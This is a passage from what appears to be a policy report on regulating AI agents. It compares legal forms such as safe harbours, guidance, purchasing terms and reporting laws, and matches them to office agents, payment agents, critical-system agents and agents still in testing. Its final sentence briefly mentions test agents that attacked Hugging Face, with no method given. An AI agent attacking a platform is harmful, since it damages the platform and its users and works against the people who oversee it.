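| Safe harbour | As fast as the standard, if the law accepts new versions | Courts or regulators decide who gets the protection | Can get worse, because victims may lose claims | Low, since it is optional |
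| Guidance as evidence | As fast as the guidance | Anyone with a claim | Only after harm, and only for those who can sue | Low until someone sues |
| Purchasing terms | With each new contract | The government as buyer | Mostly indirect | Falls on suppliers, who may raise prices |
| Reporting or record-keeping law | Slow | A regulator, and courts that need the records | Better warnings and evidence, but no compensation | Low to moderate |

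### Which form suits which agent

Guidance and general law are probably enough for an agent that books meeting rooms and drafts letters. If the agent handles employees' personal data, a statutory code would help. A special logging duty would burden thousands of offices for little benefit. But the agent needs stricter treatment if it gets write access to a customer database.

Agents that move money are best regulated through the banks and payment companies that a financial regulator already supervises. The regulator could require these firms to check identity, apply a cumulative limit and keep a log, and it could review the size of the limit every two years.

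Agents in critical systems, such as hospitals and power grids, need binding rules that apply before anyone switches the agents on, because a mistake could hurt many people who never chose to use them. Montana's law is a start, but under it a company could consider an outside standard and then reject it. The regulator for each sector should be able to require particular controls and reports of near misses. A broad safe harbour would be a bad choice here because it could take away compensation where the injuries are worst.

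Agents that a developer is still testing, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, usually have no sector regulator and no buyer, so a reporting law that covers near misses suits them best.
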